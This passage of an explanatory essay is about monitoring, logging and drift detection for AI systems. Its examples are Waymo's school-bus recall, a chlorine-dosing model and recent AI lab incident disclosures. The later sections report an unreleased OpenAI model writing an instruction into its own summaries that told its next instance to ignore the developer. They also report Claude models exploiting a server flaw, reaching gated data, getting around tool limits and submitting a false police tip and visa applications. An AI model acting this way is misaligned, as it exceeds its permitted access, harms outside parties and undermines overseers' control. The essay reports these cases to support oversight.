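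That distance is now within reach, since Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver by 2026. Injuries are also far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. A gap that large over so many miles is unlikely to be due to chance. But the figure is Waymo's own, and the comparison is fair only if the human data cover similar roads and conditions.

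A fleet's safety record describes past software. Suppose a company updates the software in 3,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That would take about 20 months, and the company will probably have replaced the new version by then. After 11 weeks, the fleet has driven about 35 million miles. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is then 8.7 per 100 million miles, eight times the human rate used in the calculation.

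Miles driven with the old version are still relevant if the update changed little that matters. The mileage can't show whether that is the case, and engineers can misjudge it. Waymo announced the recall described next in the same statement that gave its twelvefold figure.

### The school-bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo explained why its cars sometimes drove on. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. It had not caused this problem until software released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle,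 and moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | Field monitoring records the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee orders an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars |
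| 2 December | Its safety board decides on a formal recall |

Waymo knew of 12 police citations from this fault and no collisions. Its monitoring worked fairly well, since the fix began about six weeks after the first case. Replaying recorded school-bus stops through the new software might have revealed the fault before release, because the car's decision to move off would have differed from the recording.

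Violations continued after the software update, with the Austin school district reporting five more in November (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). On 24 November the regulator wrote to Waymo about 19 documented cases in the city, asking whether the company had a fix and whether it would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). By late January the district had counted 23 cases (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

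On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) describes the inquiry as a challenge to the 2025 recall.

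The update may have corrected the fault described in the filing but left others. Atlanta's schools have counted nine violations since May 2025, three months before the August release, so some probably had a different cause. The remote agent's wrong answer in January was another cause. Waymo was still reviewing data on bus light patterns with the Austin district in December, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). This suggests that its engineers were also looking at how the cars recognise the signals.

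Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a car can pass a school bus without being cited, as happened in the first known case. Waymo also believes the updated cars do better than human drivers, but human drivers set a low standard. On 12 January, six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the same bus.

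A direct count of violations would be more informative. Waymo's safety chief told a local station that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 3,000 a week, ten school weeks would give 30,000 encounters. If a check against bus cameras found no violations, the 3/n bound would put the rate below one in 10,000. Waymo would have to restart the count after any update that could affect the behaviour.

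### What the log should contain

Waymo could connect the violations to one release because it knew which software each car was running. A pipeline's log should let an investigator reconstruct each decision in the same way. Besides the separate identity for the AI mentioned earlier, CISA asks for times, inputs and outputs. At the waterworks, the record of the bucket accident could include:

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
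|---|---|---|
| Synchronised time | 10:04:12, on a clock that all devices share | Whether the reading or the dose changed first |
| Raw input | The probe's signal before smoothing | Whether the error began in the sensor or the software |
| Retrieved records | A laboratory result and its date | Whether the model used outdated information |
| Model version | The version and settings in use | Whether the fault began with an update |
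| Output | Requested dose of 10 mg/L | What the model tried to do |
| Command executed | Delivered dose of 5 mg/L | Whether the cap worked |
| Human actions | An operator silences an alarm | What people did, and when |
| Identity | The model's own account | Whether the model or a person changed the setpoint |

Unsynchronised clocks can make an effect appear in the log before its cause. Suppose the crew lifts the probe at 10:00 and the model raises the dose at 10:01 in response to the falling reading. If the probe's clock runs three minutes fast, the log will show the reading falling at 10:03, and an investigator may conclude that the model raised the dose for no reason.

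A minute-by-minute record of the tank takes up little space, but a car's cameras produce too much data to keep everything. The car's designers might continuously store the last few minutes and save them permanently after a hard brake, a takeover or a disagreement between sensors. This would miss failures that cause none of these events, so the car should also save random samples of ordinary driving.

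### Detecting drift

Drift can come from the model, its inputs or the process, and each calls for a different comparison.

- To check the model, the engineer replays the same set of recorded inputs every week. If the outputs change, somebody has changed the model or its settings. With an LLM she has to repeat each input several times, because its outputs usually vary at random.
- To check the inputs, she compares them with the training data. If the river was dirtier than anything in that data for 1 percent of hours last year and 8 percent this year, the model is now working more often in conditions it has not learned.
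- To check the process, she compares laboratory results with the concentrations that the model expected from its doses. If the model and inputs are stable but these differences grow, something else has changed, such as the strength of the chlorine solution.

Averaging can reveal drift that single tests miss. Suppose a hand test typically differs from the expected value by 0.2 mg/L in either direction, which would hide a steady error of 0.1 mg/L. If the differences are independent, the average of 28 daily tests varies by only about 0.04 mg/L, so the steady error becomes noticeable after four weeks. A faulty batch of test chemicals would also shift the average, so the laboratory should change batches during the month.

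Closed-loop operation can hide drift in the chlorine reading, so the dose, the operators' corrections and the share of commands that the limits block are more informative than the reading itself. CISA suggests starting with fixed thresholds and moving to more sophisticated anomaly detection as operators gain experience. The waterworks might return the model to advisory use if the monthly error exceeds 0.2 mg/L, then apply the same conditions as for a restart after a stop.

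### When the log does not reveal the cause

A complete log can show that a model raised the dose after a reading fell, but not that the probe was in a bucket unless somebody recorded that. The engineer can rerun the model, changing one input at a time, to see which mattered, but this does not explain why training produced that response. With an LLM, the failure may not recur when she repeats the input, and the model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose the action. CISA calls it an open question whether current tools for explaining models are good enough for industrial control.

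In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had added instructions unrelated to its task to 27 of its own working summaries, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. One of them asked the next instance of the model to ignore the developer's messages. This happened on 18 July, and OpenAI discovered it on 9 August. The behaviour was on record without the reason for it, and the company saw no obvious benefit in training that would explain it.

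### Late discovery at Anthropic

A log is useful only if someone reads the relevant part. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed cases in which Claude models had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool.

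In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

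Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it to a Philadelphia crime website. The police learned of it only when the company told them in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did little practical harm, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable".

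A search of test transcripts can miss serious incidents. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the four break-ins described earlier. An AI agent that helped select the transcripts had overlooked a set. The company found the fourth break-in, which dated from January, in August while preparing transcripts for the outside evaluator METR.

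It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That result did not rule out the police tip, which was a different and milder kind of event.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access during a test, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, the company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

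When Anthropic replayed the reported cases against the newer safeguards, the safeguards blocked every one. Those cases had prompted the safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about behaviour nobody has seen yet. Even if the safeguards blocked all 20 of a random sample of future cases, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share they miss would be 14 percent.

Faster detection can also prevent repeats. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests filed 20 visa applications through a US State Department website, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them when the problem was discovered. If someone had noticed the first application in May, Anthropic could have corrected the test before it filed the other 19.
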